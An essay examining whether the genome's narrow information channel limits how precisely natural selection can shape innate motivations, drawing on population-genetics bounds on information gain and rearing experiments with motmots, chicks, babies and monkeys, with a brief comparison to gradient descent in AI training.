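# Precise innate motivations and the narrow genome: does low bandwidth limit how exactly values can be shaped?

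## The argument and the ideas it uses

Many animals have fears and attractions that they did not learn from experience. Biologists attribute these to natural selection, which over many generations changes the genomes (the complete sets of inherited DNA) from which brains develop. But a genome holds much less information than a brain, and selection changes it slowly. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer that evolution could give animals only rough values, and that AI training could produce more exact ones because it conveys far more information. Whether this inference holds depends partly on how exact animals' values are.

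The turquoise-browed motmot, a relative of the kingfishers, lives in dry forest from Mexico to Costa Rica. It eats lizards and probably small snakes, and it shares its range with coral snakes, whose venom can kill a small bird in minutes. For *Innate Recognition of Coral Snake Pattern by a Possible Avian Predator* (1975), Susan Smith took nine motmots from four burrow nests when they were 6 to 20 days old and raised them in cages until they could catch their own prey. She then laid painted wooden rods, 8 cm long, on the cage floor and counted pecks for five minutes. The birds pecked 60 times at a yellow rod with red stripes and 89 times at a green rod with blue rings. They never pecked at a yellow rod with red rings, which is roughly a coral snake's pattern. Instead they flew up to the opposite corner, and many gave alarm notes. The red stripes were the same colour and width as the red rings,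 so the birds' fear depended on both the colours and their arrangement.

The sample was small, with nine birds in four shared cages, and one bird's alarm could have spread to its cage-mates, so the pecks are not independent observations. Still, chance is unlikely to explain zero pecks against 60 and 89. Smith also had good grounds for ruling out learning. Chicks in a burrow had not had an opportunity to see the pattern, and that part of Costa Rica apparently has no mildly poisonous snake with the same pattern that a motmot could survive and learn to avoid.

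### Selection, learning and reward

An optimiser is any process that repeatedly changes something so that it scores better on some measure. Natural selection is an optimiser whose measure is inclusive fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting copies that relatives carry. Genomes vary because copying introduces errors and sex shuffles the parents' variants. Variants that help their bearers leave more offspring become more common. Animals don't need to know about this measure. For example, a motmot that shies from red and yellow rings is slightly more likely to outlive its siblings.

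Learning is another optimiser. It runs within a single life, as experience strengthens some connections in the brain and weakens others, and it is much faster than selection. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope conservatively guesses that the brain makes two updates a second, whereas selection has one round per generation.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk lays out a two-level account by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, of how precise innate motivations fit with a narrow genome. One part of the brain, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. Another part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes little over a lifetime and supplies the signals from which the first part learns. The *reward machinery* is the set of genetically specified circuits that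 direct learning by marking situations as good or bad. Selection shapes the reward machinery over generations, and the reward machinery shapes what each brain learns, so selection can influence the learned contents only indirectly.

On this view, the reward machinery cannot just reward reproduction, because, as the Asterisk essay points out, that signal would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. It has to reward earlier things that usually help lead to it, such as food, warmth, play and company. Each is a *proxy*, a detectable cue that stands in for something selection favoured because it usually accompanies it. The essay suggests that beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while young squirrels attend to acorns, so that brains with very similar learning machinery develop very different skills. The reward circuits also need some senses of their own. In mammals the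 superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, responds to motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

The essay acknowledges that Byrnes's theory is "far from validated in its details", but it cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect evolved complexity to be concentrated there if the cortex were mostly a general learner, though a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do. Answering a question from CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes associates a rival school with Steven Pinker and with Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, evolutionary psychologists who give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. They think the genome builds many specialised mechanisms, such as ones for physical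 objects or social relations, and that each does some learning of its own.

### Gradient descent and the wider channel

An artificial neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together determine what output it gives for an input. To train one, engineers measure how wrong its outputs are and express the error as a single number, the loss $L$. Calculus then gives a slope for every parameter $\theta_i$: how much the loss would change if that parameter alone moved a little. *Gradient descent* moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss,

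$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times on fresh examples.

The slopes solve a problem called *credit assignment*, working out which parts of a system deserve the credit or blame for a result. Selection handles it crudely. A motmot that dies young leaves no offspring, whether the cause was a missing fear of snakes, a weak wing or bad luck. Selection credits a particular gene variant only through a statistical average, after sexual reproduction has spread the variant through many bodies and its bearers have done a little better than the rest.

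Training a network is therefore said to have a wider channel than natural selection. A network with a billion parameters gets a billion separate corrections at each step, though these are not independent pieces of information, since they all come from the same batch of examples. Selection gets something like a count of offspring for each whole animal. The corrections also directly change the numbers that produce the behaviour, whereas a mutation changes a rule for building a brain, which then learns. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky how the two processes differ, and Yudkowsky answered that the difference was about "the size of the information bottleneck". He estimated that about 7.5 megabytes of genome specify the wiring of the human brain, and that even a good mutation takes hundreds or thousands of generations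 to spread through a population.

CuriousApe11 objects to comparing natural selection with gradient descent. Natural selection sets a brain's architecture, starting state and learning rule, while gradient descent is itself a learning rule, so CuriousApe11 argues that it should be compared with the learning that happens during an animal's life. Commenters on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* make the same objection. One expects the 7.5 megabytes to hold learning algorithms, a reward function and some reflexes, much like what AI engineers code before training begins. In this comparison, the narrow genome corresponds to the engineers' code, which can be short without the trained network being crude.

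Selection alone can also train a network. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe genetic algorithms, which test a population of networks, keep the best, add random noise to their parameters and test again. These algorithms don't use gradients, but they learn complex tasks about as well as gradient descent does. This result concerns performance on tasks and may not carry over to values.

### What "innate" means

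Smith called the motmots' aversion innate, but scientists have never agreed on a definition of that word, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology (the study of behaviour as a product of evolution), relied on the *deprivation experiment*, in which researchers raise an animal with no chance to learn a behaviour and then see whether it performs the behaviour anyway.

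In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that such an experiment shows only that the behaviour can develop without the particular things the experimenter withheld, not that it unfolds from the genes alone. He also argued that calling a behaviour "innate" can hide a developmental process that nobody has explained. One of his examples was the pecking of newly hatched chicks, which the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had traced to head movements that the embryo's heartbeat causes inside the egg. On Kuo's account, pecking has a history that includes events in the egg, even though nobody teaches it. Kuo had earlier dismissed instinct theory as "finished psychology" because it discouraged people from looking for such histories. Gregory Kohn (2024), in *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954*, describes the divide that Lehrman's paper exposed between comparative psychologists and ethologists,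 and the attempt to discuss it at a conference a year later.

By 1963 Tinbergen had come to accept that a deprivation experiment can show only that a particular feature of the environment did not matter. Lorenz conceded less. Browne explains in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* that he accepted that no complete behaviour is innate, since every behaviour needs an environment to develop in. But pecking is useful to a chick, and Kuo's account, which traces pecking to the embryo's heartbeat, makes that usefulness a coincidence. Lorenz thought a close fit between behaviour and world must come from either the animal's own learning or natural selection among its ancestors. On this view, the experimenter needs to withhold only the experience that could have supplied the information, not all experience, which would be impossible.

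Lorenz's version suits a question about bandwidth because it treats selection as a channel that carries information about past environments to living animals. A trait is *innate* in this sense if it develops reliably without the specific experience that could have taught it. Genes need not be the whole cause, and *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution* goes further, arguing that genetic causation is neither necessary nor sufficient for innateness. Calling the motmot's avoidance of red and yellow rings innate means that the bird did not need to see a coral snake to acquire it. How a motmot embryo grows a brain that produces this avoidance is still an open question, and Lehrman's complaint applies to anyone who treats the word "innate" as the answer.

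Inferring innateness from adult behaviour alone is much riskier. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. They do badly when the rule concerns numbers and colours, but well when it concerns cheating, such as drinking under age. Yudkowsky cites the usual explanation, that people have a built-in cheat detector. A commenter under *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* tried the puzzle on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI language model. It failed the abstract version ten times out of ten and solved a version about hands on hot stoves nine times out of ten. Nobody built a cheat detector into the model, and the stove version involves no cheating. Learning can evidently produce a pattern that looks like an inborn mechanism, though ten runs on a system that learned from human writing show little about people.

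### Motivations and their precision

A *motivation*, or value, is a lasting tendency to seek or avoid a kind of thing. Wanting a lizard is a motivation, whereas catching it takes a skill and blinking is a reflex. The psychologist William McDougall gave a fuller account in 1908, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which an instinct disposes its owner to notice objects of a certain class, feel a particular excitement about them, and act on them or at least feel an impulse to. The motmots' alarm notes and retreat fit this account better than they fit a flinch, although five-minute trials cannot show how long the fear lasts.

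*Precision* is how closely the things that trigger a motivation match the things it evolved to track. It needs separate scores for the conditions in which the motivation evolved and for new conditions.

In ancestral conditions, the motmot's fear works well but leads to some errors. Several snakes in the region mimic the coral snake's bands, and some of them have no venom, so a motmot that avoids those misses a safe meal. Smith concluded that mimics can gain protection from birds that have the aversion. Missing a meal harms the bird far less than a bite would. In the new conditions of a laboratory, a painted stick triggers the full alarm response.

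The two scores can also diverge as the world changes. Female sticklebacks, which are small fish, court males with red bellies, even when they have had no chance to learn the preference. Browne retells a case from the biologist Ernst Mayr, in which the sticklebacks of a stream system on the Olympic Peninsula turned black about 8,000 years ago. Given a choice between a black male and a red one, females from that population chose the red male five times out of six. The preference once led females to suitable mates, but the stream no longer has any red males. The preference may have persisted because selection is slow. Selection may also have had nothing to act on, however much information it could carry, because a female who never meets a red male loses nothing by preferring one.

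### The claim and the counterargument

*Genomic bandwidth* is the amount of information natural selection can add to a genome per generation. *Storage capacity* is the total amount a genome can hold. Even at low bandwidth, a genome can accumulate a lot of information over enough generations. The claim being examined is that bandwidth limits how precisely values can be shaped. On this view, animals care about proxies for fitness rather than fitness itself because selection can add so little information in each generation, and a training method with more bandwidth would produce values closer to the intended ones.

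Proxies have other possible explanations. Yudkowsky himself gives one in Alexander and Yudkowsky, which is that our ancestors did not know what led to fitness. A mutation that makes rotten food disgusting is a small change. For a desire for fitness to have the same effect, an animal would also have to be born knowing how rotten food reduces its number of offspring. It is not obvious that a faster channel would have been the easiest way to supply that knowledge.

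The counterargument grants that the channel is narrow and denies that this is what makes values rough:

1. The channel from selection to the genome is narrow. Information theory and population genetics bear on this, by estimating how many bits a genome holds and how many selection can add per generation.
2. Selection reliably installs specific motivations anyway. Rearing experiments like Smith's test this in animals. Studies of disgust, mate choice, kinship and parental care test it in people, whom nobody can ethically raise in isolation. Motivations that fire at the wrong things count as evidence against it.
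3. Compact reward machinery installs them. "Compact" means having a short *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify something given the machinery that already exists. Genetic and brain-circuit experiments can show whether a small change switches or redirects a whole motivation. Theories of how a fixed reward signal attaches to a concept learned later, and experiments with artificial networks, bear on whether a short specification is enough for anything more abstract than coloured rings.
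4. So narrowness is not what limits precision. No experiment observes this directly. The relevant evidence is the pattern of errors: whether motivations miss where a better specification would have needed more bits, or where the animal had no usable cue, selection was weak, or the world had changed.

Someone who accepts the first three steps can still doubt the fourth. The motivations that biologists find easiest to demonstrate may be the ones with a simple cue. Red and yellow rings take few bits to describe, but inclusive fitness has no such visible cue. Selection may also have had a great many generations to shape the motmot's fear of coral snakes. A narrow channel could therefore produce a precise fear of an old and stable danger, yet fail to produce an equally precise motivation when the target is recent or keeps changing.

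Another dispute concerns what the size of the reward machinery implies about the resulting values. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, proposes that evolution forced human motivation through a few low-bandwidth channels, and that human values are simple enough for an AI to learn only because of this. A commenter on the post replies that a short reward function sets no good bound on the complexity of the values a brain learns from it, because the brain also draws on an enormous amount of experience. If that is right, a small genome can lead to elaborate values. Those values need not be precise, because selection did not determine the experience, and a detailed value can still be directed at the wrong thing.

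## How much information a genome holds and how fast selection adds to it

The claim that the genome is too narrow a channel to specify values precisely can draw on three different numbers. The human genome can store at most 6 billion bits. The most that selection can add per generation is between about one bit and several thousand, depending on whose model is right. Describing one motivation may take only a few dozen bits, if the animal already has the senses and responses that the motivation connects. Arguments can easily switch between these numbers. For example, Yudkowsky's answer to Alexander starts with the size of the genome and soon moves to how slowly mutations spread.

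### Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Each base is one of four kinds, so it can hold $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and the whole genome can hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. For the sake of the estimate, Yudkowsky then supposes that 90% of the genome is junk, meaning DNA whose sequence makes no difference to the organism, which leaves 75 megabytes. He also supposes that a tenth of the remainder specifies how to wire a brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes, or 60 million bits.

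The guess about junk holds up fairly well. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) cites an estimate that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection. It adds that even this part probably holds less than 2 bits per base, because other sequences would often work just as well. But the rest of the genome could hold a considerable amount in total, spread over bases whose individual effects are too small to detect. So 75 megabytes could be too high or too low.

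The guess about wiring has no stated basis, and the genome may not have a separate part for the brain, since many genes that neurons use are also active in muscle or gut. But the exact figure matters little for Yudkowsky's comparison. He gives the brain 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At one bit per synapse, that is 12.5 terabytes, over 300,000 times as much as the genome could specify even if half of its 75 megabytes went to wiring. The genome therefore cannot list the contents of an adult brain, but it could still have room for motivations, which are a small part of those contents.

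### One bit per generation

Suppose $N$ variants compete and selection keeps one. Identifying the winner takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so the contest can supply at most that much information, regardless of why the winner succeeded. If selection keeps $M$ of the $N$ variants, it supplies at most $\log_2(N/M)$ bits.

Yudkowsky used this reasoning in 2007, in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has kept one in eight, which gives 3 bits. He put the figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit, because many deaths are due to chance rather than genes. He also stressed that this figure applies to the whole gene pool, so the bit is split among all the variants under selection.

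The argument goes back to Motoo Kimura, whom *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* counts among the first population geneticists to treat selection as a process that gains information about the environment. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had shown that making a gene variant universal takes the same number of deaths whether its advantage is large or small, because a smaller advantage means fewer deaths per generation over more generations. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura pointed out that this total equals the information gained. If a fraction $p$ of the population carries a variant and selection spreads it to everyone, the gain is $-\log_2 p$ bits. For a variant that starts in one animal out of 1,024, that is 10 bits.

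Kimura's 1961 limit of one bit per generation assumes that the population doubles each generation and half then die. If only animals without a given variant die, the variant's share of the population doubles, which adds one bit. A variant carried by one animal in 1,024 therefore takes at least ten generations to spread to the whole population.

Robert Worden, now at University College London, extended the limit to species that reproduce sexually. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, restates the result of his 1995 paper, *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. If each mating pair has $b$ offspring on average, then over the long run a species gains less than about

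$$\log_2(b/2) \text{ bits per generation.}$$

Worden counts only information that shows in the phenotype, meaning the animal's observable body and behaviour. A species in which every animal has blue eyes holds one more bit of information than a species in which half have blue eyes and half brown. A species whose weights vary by 5 kg around the average also holds one more bit than one whose weights vary by 10 kg. This measure suits a question about precision, because each extra bit halves the spread of a trait. By the same measure, halving the range of things that trigger a fear would take one bit.

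All traits share the information that selection adds, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation, and any one part of the phenotype to gain typically a small fraction of a bit. He concludes that the human brain has gained very little design information in the last 2 million years compared with what mammals already had. With 20-year generations, the brain could have gained at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, in that time.

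The limit can be exceeded in the short term. Worden imagines moles in which a single gene has switched off eye growth, but the other instructions for building eyes survive. Their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations, recovering a great deal of expressed information. He also concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous.

### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay reached a far higher figure in 1999 and repeated it in his 2003 information theory textbook. In his model, each genome is a string of $G$ bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half survives.

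If the genomes start out random, the number of good bits averages $G/2$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2$. Cutting off the lower half of a bell curve raises its average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the first round of selection gains about $0.4\sqrt{G}$ good bits. Without sex, gains this large soon stop, because the survivors' offspring are near copies of them and only mutation renews the differences between animals. MacKay found that such a population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, each child inherits a different mixture of its parents' good bits, which restores the differences, so the population can keep gaining on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation. Worden notes that this could mean 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million bits.

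MacKay thought that he and Worden disagreed because Worden's model gives each genotype a fixed chance of having offspring, whereas real animals compete. Worden calls this a red herring and objects instead to the assumption that each good bit adds separately to fitness. He argues that a protein folds properly only if many parts of its sequence suit one another, and that a chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so fitness is at least a product of the contributions of different genes. He also objects that good variants are rare and that selection must wait for them to arise.

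Selection in MacKay's model depends only on how the animals rank, so the result would be the same if each good bit multiplied fitness by 1.01 instead of adding one. This weakens Worden's objection about products, but the objection still holds where a part is useless without the others, as in the first evolution of an eye. However, many traits that already vary within a species depend on large numbers of variants with small effects, and MacKay's model is a reasonable approximation for those traits.

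Hledík and colleagues later proved a bound that covers several standard models of population genetics. They define information as the difference that selection makes to the outcome of evolution. Imagine running evolution many times with selection and many times without it. If $\psi(u)$ is the probability of outcome $u$ with selection and $\varphi(u)$ is its probability without, the information is

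$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2 \frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}.$$

If selection fixes $n$ bases that would otherwise be random, then $D = 2n$ bits. The outcome can be a trait, a genotype or the make-up of the whole population. Traits never hold more information than genotypes, and genotypes never hold more than the population, so a limit on the information in the population also applies to genotypes and traits.

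The limit depends on how unequally the animals reproduce. If a share $x_g$ of the population has genotype $g$, and $w_g$ is that genotype's expected number of offspring divided by the average, the cost of selection is

$$C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g.$$

When half the animals leave no offspring and the other half leave twice the average, $C$ is one bit. Kimura's and Worden's limits amount to saying that a population cannot gain more than $C$ per generation. Hledík and colleagues' limit is

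$$\Delta D \le k N \langle C \rangle,$$

where $N$ is the number of animals, $\langle C \rangle$ is the expected cost, and $k$ is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

The factor $N$, which makes an enormous difference, comes from counting every birth. In a sexual population of 10,000, each generation involves 20,000 choices of a parent, and selection biases each one. The earlier limits came from models without chance. In a real population, chance determines whether most variants spread or disappear, and selection adds the most information per unit of cost by slightly shifting the odds for many variants at once. Strong selection is much less efficient. If only the carriers of a new variant reproduce, the variant takes over in one generation, but each unit of cost adds only one bit.

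Kimura had himself arrived at a limit that grows with population size by 1995. Kimura, in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, asked how many favourable mutations can spread at the same time and answered

$$n < -\frac{N_e}{2}\ln(1 - L_T).$$

Here $N_e$ is the effective population number, the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. $L_T$ is roughly the share of reproduction available for promoting new variants through selection. Kimura thought an $L_T$ of 0.1 was reasonable for large mammals, which gives about 500 mutations at once when $N_e$ is 10,000.

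With the same effective population and a cost of 0.03 bits, Hledík and colleagues' formula allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity in a million generations. They think this is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains. Still, over Worden's 2 million years of human evolution, 600 bits per generation comes to 7.5 megabytes, compared with his 12.5 kilobytes, so theory alone leaves a 600-fold uncertainty about how much selection could have changed the human brain in that time.

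A genome can also hold many bits without specifying a detailed design. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, 40 organisms each had a genome of 1,000 sites, and each good variant raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained about 0.09 bits per site, or 88 bits in total. All 88 described a single trait, the number of good variants, which selection had pushed far above the number expected by chance. Tuning one quantity, such as the strength of a fear, could likewise use up bits without making the fear more specific.

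### Upkeep and unused space

Selection also has to preserve the information it has added, because copying errors keep damaging it. In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky reasoned that every harmful mutation eventually leads to one death. A mutation that carries a 0.01% risk of death may spread to 10,000 people first, but it still causes one death. He calculated that mammals could maintain about 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes, assuming one copying error per 100 million bases and one bit of selection per generation.

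Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it did not give that result. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might allow the whole genome to be meaningful. In an addendum to *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation. He still believed that species gain about one bit per generation, because that rate fits the observed pace of evolution.

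Hledík and colleagues' analysis suggests what went wrong. With a mutation rate $\mu$ per site, strong selection maintains about $0.7/\mu$ bits per unit of cost, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure. Weak selection with sex can maintain about

$$\frac{N}{\mu(1 + 4N\mu)}$$

bits per unit of cost. When $N\mu$ is large this becomes $1/(4\mu^2)$, the inverse square that Wei Dai reported. With 10,000 animals and one error per 100 million bases it is about a trillion bits, far more than the human genome can hold. These are results for idealised sites, and interactions between genes could make upkeep harder.

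People on AI forums often argue that animals are not short of genetic storage, because most of the genome is junk. If passing on more information had helped animals, they say, a genome with more useful content would have evolved. One reply is that junk is almost no burden to keep, whereas useful DNA needs selection to protect it. A commenter who had made the argument answered that this burden is fixed per gene, so an animal could inherit any number of useful genes as long as each one's benefit outweighed its burden. Another commenter doubted this, because selection works through deaths, and all the genes have to share a limited number of them.

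Hledík and colleagues' result supports the first commenter on the narrow point, at least for sexual species and weakly selected variants. Storage does not seem to limit animals' motivations. But unused space doesn't show that more information would have been useless. A new motivation might have helped and still not evolved, because the right mutations never arose or because the intermediate steps gave no benefit. Parents also can't add what they have learned to their DNA, so a master flint-knapper's children have to learn the craft from the beginning, even if their genomes have plenty of unused space.

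### When the genome is not a blueprint

Some biologists object to treating the genome as a store of instructions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* summarizes findings since the Human Genome Project. The genome's roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes make up only about 2% of its sequence. Hundreds of thousands of other stretches, perhaps millions, help switch those genes on and off. The proteins that bind to these stretches usually act in groups, and the same protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and silence it in another. The folding of the DNA and the chemical marks attached to it also affect gene activity. An organism depends on its diet, surroundings, microbes and, in humans, culture as well.

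The number of bases is a poor guide to how much a genome specifies about an animal. Many different sequences may have the same effect, which makes the count too high. Development also relies on conditions outside the DNA that stay the same in every generation, such as gravity and light, so a genome can produce a brain that handles them well without specifying them.

The objection doesn't remove the limit, however. Given the same egg and the same surroundings, two animals can differ for genetic reasons only if their DNA differs, and 3 billion bases can differ in only a limited number of ways. Complicated regulation can make a small genetic change produce a large and useful effect. Some motivations therefore require less genetic change, but the number of possible genomes stays the same.

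### The price of one motivation

Information theorists write $K(x \mid m)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when $m$ is already available. When $x$ is a motivation, $m$ is everything the animal has before $x$ evolves, including its eyes, muscles and existing fears.

Suppose that a bird's visual system already distinguishes 32 colours, 32 patterns and 32 sizes. There are then $32^4$, or about a million, combinations of two colours, a pattern and a size. Picking out one of them, such as red and yellow in rings of a certain width, takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$ bits. Connecting it to one of 32 existing responses, such as the alarm and retreat that Smith saw in her motmots, takes 5 more. The numbers of colours, patterns and sizes are invented, but doubling all three would add only 4 bits to the first step.

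At one bit per generation, selection could supply the 20 bits in 20 generations. It would take 2,000 generations at a hundredth of a bit, which is closer to what Worden expects for a single part of an animal. Real evolution could be slower still because, by Yudkowsky's estimate, even one good mutation needs hundreds or thousands of generations to spread. For comparison, Worden supposes in one example that a fairly complex innovation, such as a sense organ for electric fields or a new way of evading predators, takes 40 bits.

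Byrnes guesses that describing the whole human reward machinery would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. At 40 characters a line and one byte per character, 3,000 lines come to 120 kilobytes, or 960,000 bits. That is 1.6% of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes.

Selection would need 960,000 generations to supply this information at one bit per generation, and 96 million at a hundredth of a bit. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years. If generations lasted two years on average, that is 250 million generations, so even the slower rate leaves enough time. Selection could have added much less information for motivations that are unique to humans. On Worden's figures, 2 million years allows 12.5 kilobytes for the entire brain. At a hundredth of a bit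 per generation, the same period allows 1,000 bits, enough for 50 choices of 20 bits each.

All these amounts of information depend on what the animal already has. The pseudocode "if a snake is near, feel fear" is short because the reader knows what a snake is. If the animal doesn't already have a snake detector, the information needed to build one has to be counted too. A motivation with a short description in English may therefore take much more information to specify in genes, and nobody has a general way to convert one length into the other.

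A limit on bits per generation can therefore rule out some claims about the total. If Worden is right, humans cannot have evolved a megabyte of new motivations since their brains began to expand. But the limit cannot show whether a particular motivation could have evolved, because that also depends on whether the early steps were useful. If each correct bit of a 20-bit choice helps a little, selection can accumulate the bits one by one, but if nothing helps until all 20 are right, finding them takes about a million trials. A motmot that avoided anything red might already have survived slightly more often, and one that avoided red with yellow slightly more often again. Selection might never find a description of the same length whose parts did nothing on their own.

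## Rearing experiments: fears and attachments present without experience

Population genetics allows for specific innate motivations, but it can't show which ones animals have. To find out, researchers rely on deprivation experiments like Smith's with the motmots.

To test whether an animal innately fears snakes, experimenters must raise it away from snakes and from any companion that already fears them. They then show it its first snake, usually a model or a picture, so that smell and sound don't affect its response.

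The choice of what to compare the snake with also limits what we can conclude about how precise the innate response is. If a chick walks towards a stuffed hen rather than an empty corner, it may simply like objects. If it prefers the hen to a box covered in hen feathers, it must be responding to more than colour and texture. The more alike the two objects are, the more exactly the experiment can identify what the *template*, a simple innate detector for a sensory pattern, responds to.

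Even a careful experiment leaves two other explanations open. Embryos can have relevant experiences in the egg or womb, as Kuo argued about pecking. An animal's senses may also respond strongly to some general feature, such as high contrast, for reasons unrelated to the motivation being tested.

### Chicks and the stuffed hen

Domestic chicks suit these experiments because they can walk soon after hatching. An experimenter can hatch them in darkness and make the test the first thing they see. Chicks also have a strong reason to find their mother, who shelters and warms them and leads them to food. They learn what she looks like through *imprinting*. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues, 2024) describes imprinting as a fast-learning mechanism. But a chick that attached itself to whatever it saw first could end up following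 an object instead of its mother.

In the 1980s, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn tested whether anything steers chicks towards hens before they imprint, using a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* describes one of the alternatives in this line of work, a box with pieces of a hen's pelt pasted on it at random. Chicks preferred the hen to the box, even though the box had the hen's texture and a neat, roughly symmetrical outline.

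The head seemed to matter most, since chicks showed no preference between a whole hen and a hen's head mounted on a box. But *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that the original evidence for this was mostly indirect or negative. Finding no preference does not prove that chicks treat two objects alike, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real preference. The same article says that the template may also extend to the heads of other birds and even of mammals that prey on chicks.

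Chicks also respond to the way things move. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) showed dark-reared chicks animations made up only of points of light on the torso and limbs of a moving animal. The chicks preferred to approach the patterns that moved like an animal. The alternative, according to *Naïve Chicks Prefer Hollow Objects*, was a hen rotating rigidly on a vertical axis, so a preference for movement in general could not explain the choice. The movements of a cat also attracted the chicks. Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that the template picks out anything that moves semi-rigidly, as vertebrates do, and that this helps the chick learn about the particular animal in front of it.

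Newly hatched chicks also prefer hollow objects, and Freeland and colleagues found that they approach red things and large things. Some findings of this kind do not replicate reliably. An earlier study reported that chicks prefer slowly rotating objects, but when Lemaire (2020) tried to reproduce the result in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, the chicks strongly preferred fast ones.

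The evidence fits several simple detectors better than one inherited picture of a hen. Each detector would probably take few bits to specify, and the ones for heads and movement don't distinguish a hen from a cat. Yet the attachment is precise in natural conditions, because the first large animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother. Imprinting then supplies the details, so the genome doesn't have to contain them. The attachment goes wrong when the surroundings change, as when chicks without a hen follow the person who looks after them.

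The template also seems to vary genetically. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* compared three breeds. In the first five minutes of the test, the chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one (p < 0.001), with no significant difference between breeds. The breeds then diverged, and over the whole test two of them appeared to have no preference. Genes may therefore affect how long the attraction lasts, which would give selection variation to act on. Averaging only over the whole test would have hidden the innate preference in those two breeds.

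### Newborn babies and faces

Researchers can't raise babies in darkness, so they test newborns as early as they can. Carolyn Goren and colleagues in 1975, and Johnson and colleagues in 1991, moved simple drawings in front of newborns and measured how well the babies followed them. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, babies a few hours old followed a face-like pattern, with two spots above and one below, better than a scrambled face, an upside-down one or a blank shape. Later experiments have repeated the basic finding. According to *Face Orientation and Motion Differently Affect the Deployment of Visual Attention*, newborns prefer upright faces in both still and moving images, and in both drawings and realistic pictures.

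It is less clear that newborns have a template for faces. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* describes a more general bias, in which newborns look longer at geometric patterns with more elements in the upper part. An upright face is one such pattern, so this bias could explain their interest in faces. *Origins of Knowledge* lists top-heavy patterns among those that babies followed less well than faces, which counts against this explanation. But *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* describes it as unclear whether newborns prefer faces as such or a lower-level visual feature of them.

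The difference may have little practical effect on a newborn. Few top-heavy patterns come close to a baby's eyes except the faces of people holding it, so a general bias would usually lead the baby to look at a face. But the difference does affect what the experiments show about selection. If the bias is a by-product of how the visual system works, selection may have added no information specifically about faces.

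The other difficulty is that a baby a few hours old has normally seen several faces already. *Face detection mechanisms* cites one report of the preference within minutes of birth and another from before birth, which leave less time for learning. Monkeys provide cleaner evidence. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that researchers raised for several months without letting them see a face. The monkeys still preferred faces, and human faces attracted them as much as monkey faces did. When the researchers then showed them only one kind, their preference shifted towards that kind. As with imprinting, a coarse template came first and experience narrowed it.

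One explanation for the face template, known as CONSPEC, is that it directs young animals towards their caregivers. This fits chicks, monkeys and people, but *Face detection mechanisms* reports the same preference for face-like patterns in newly hatched tortoises, whose mothers do not look after them. The template may be older than parental care, or may have had some other use.

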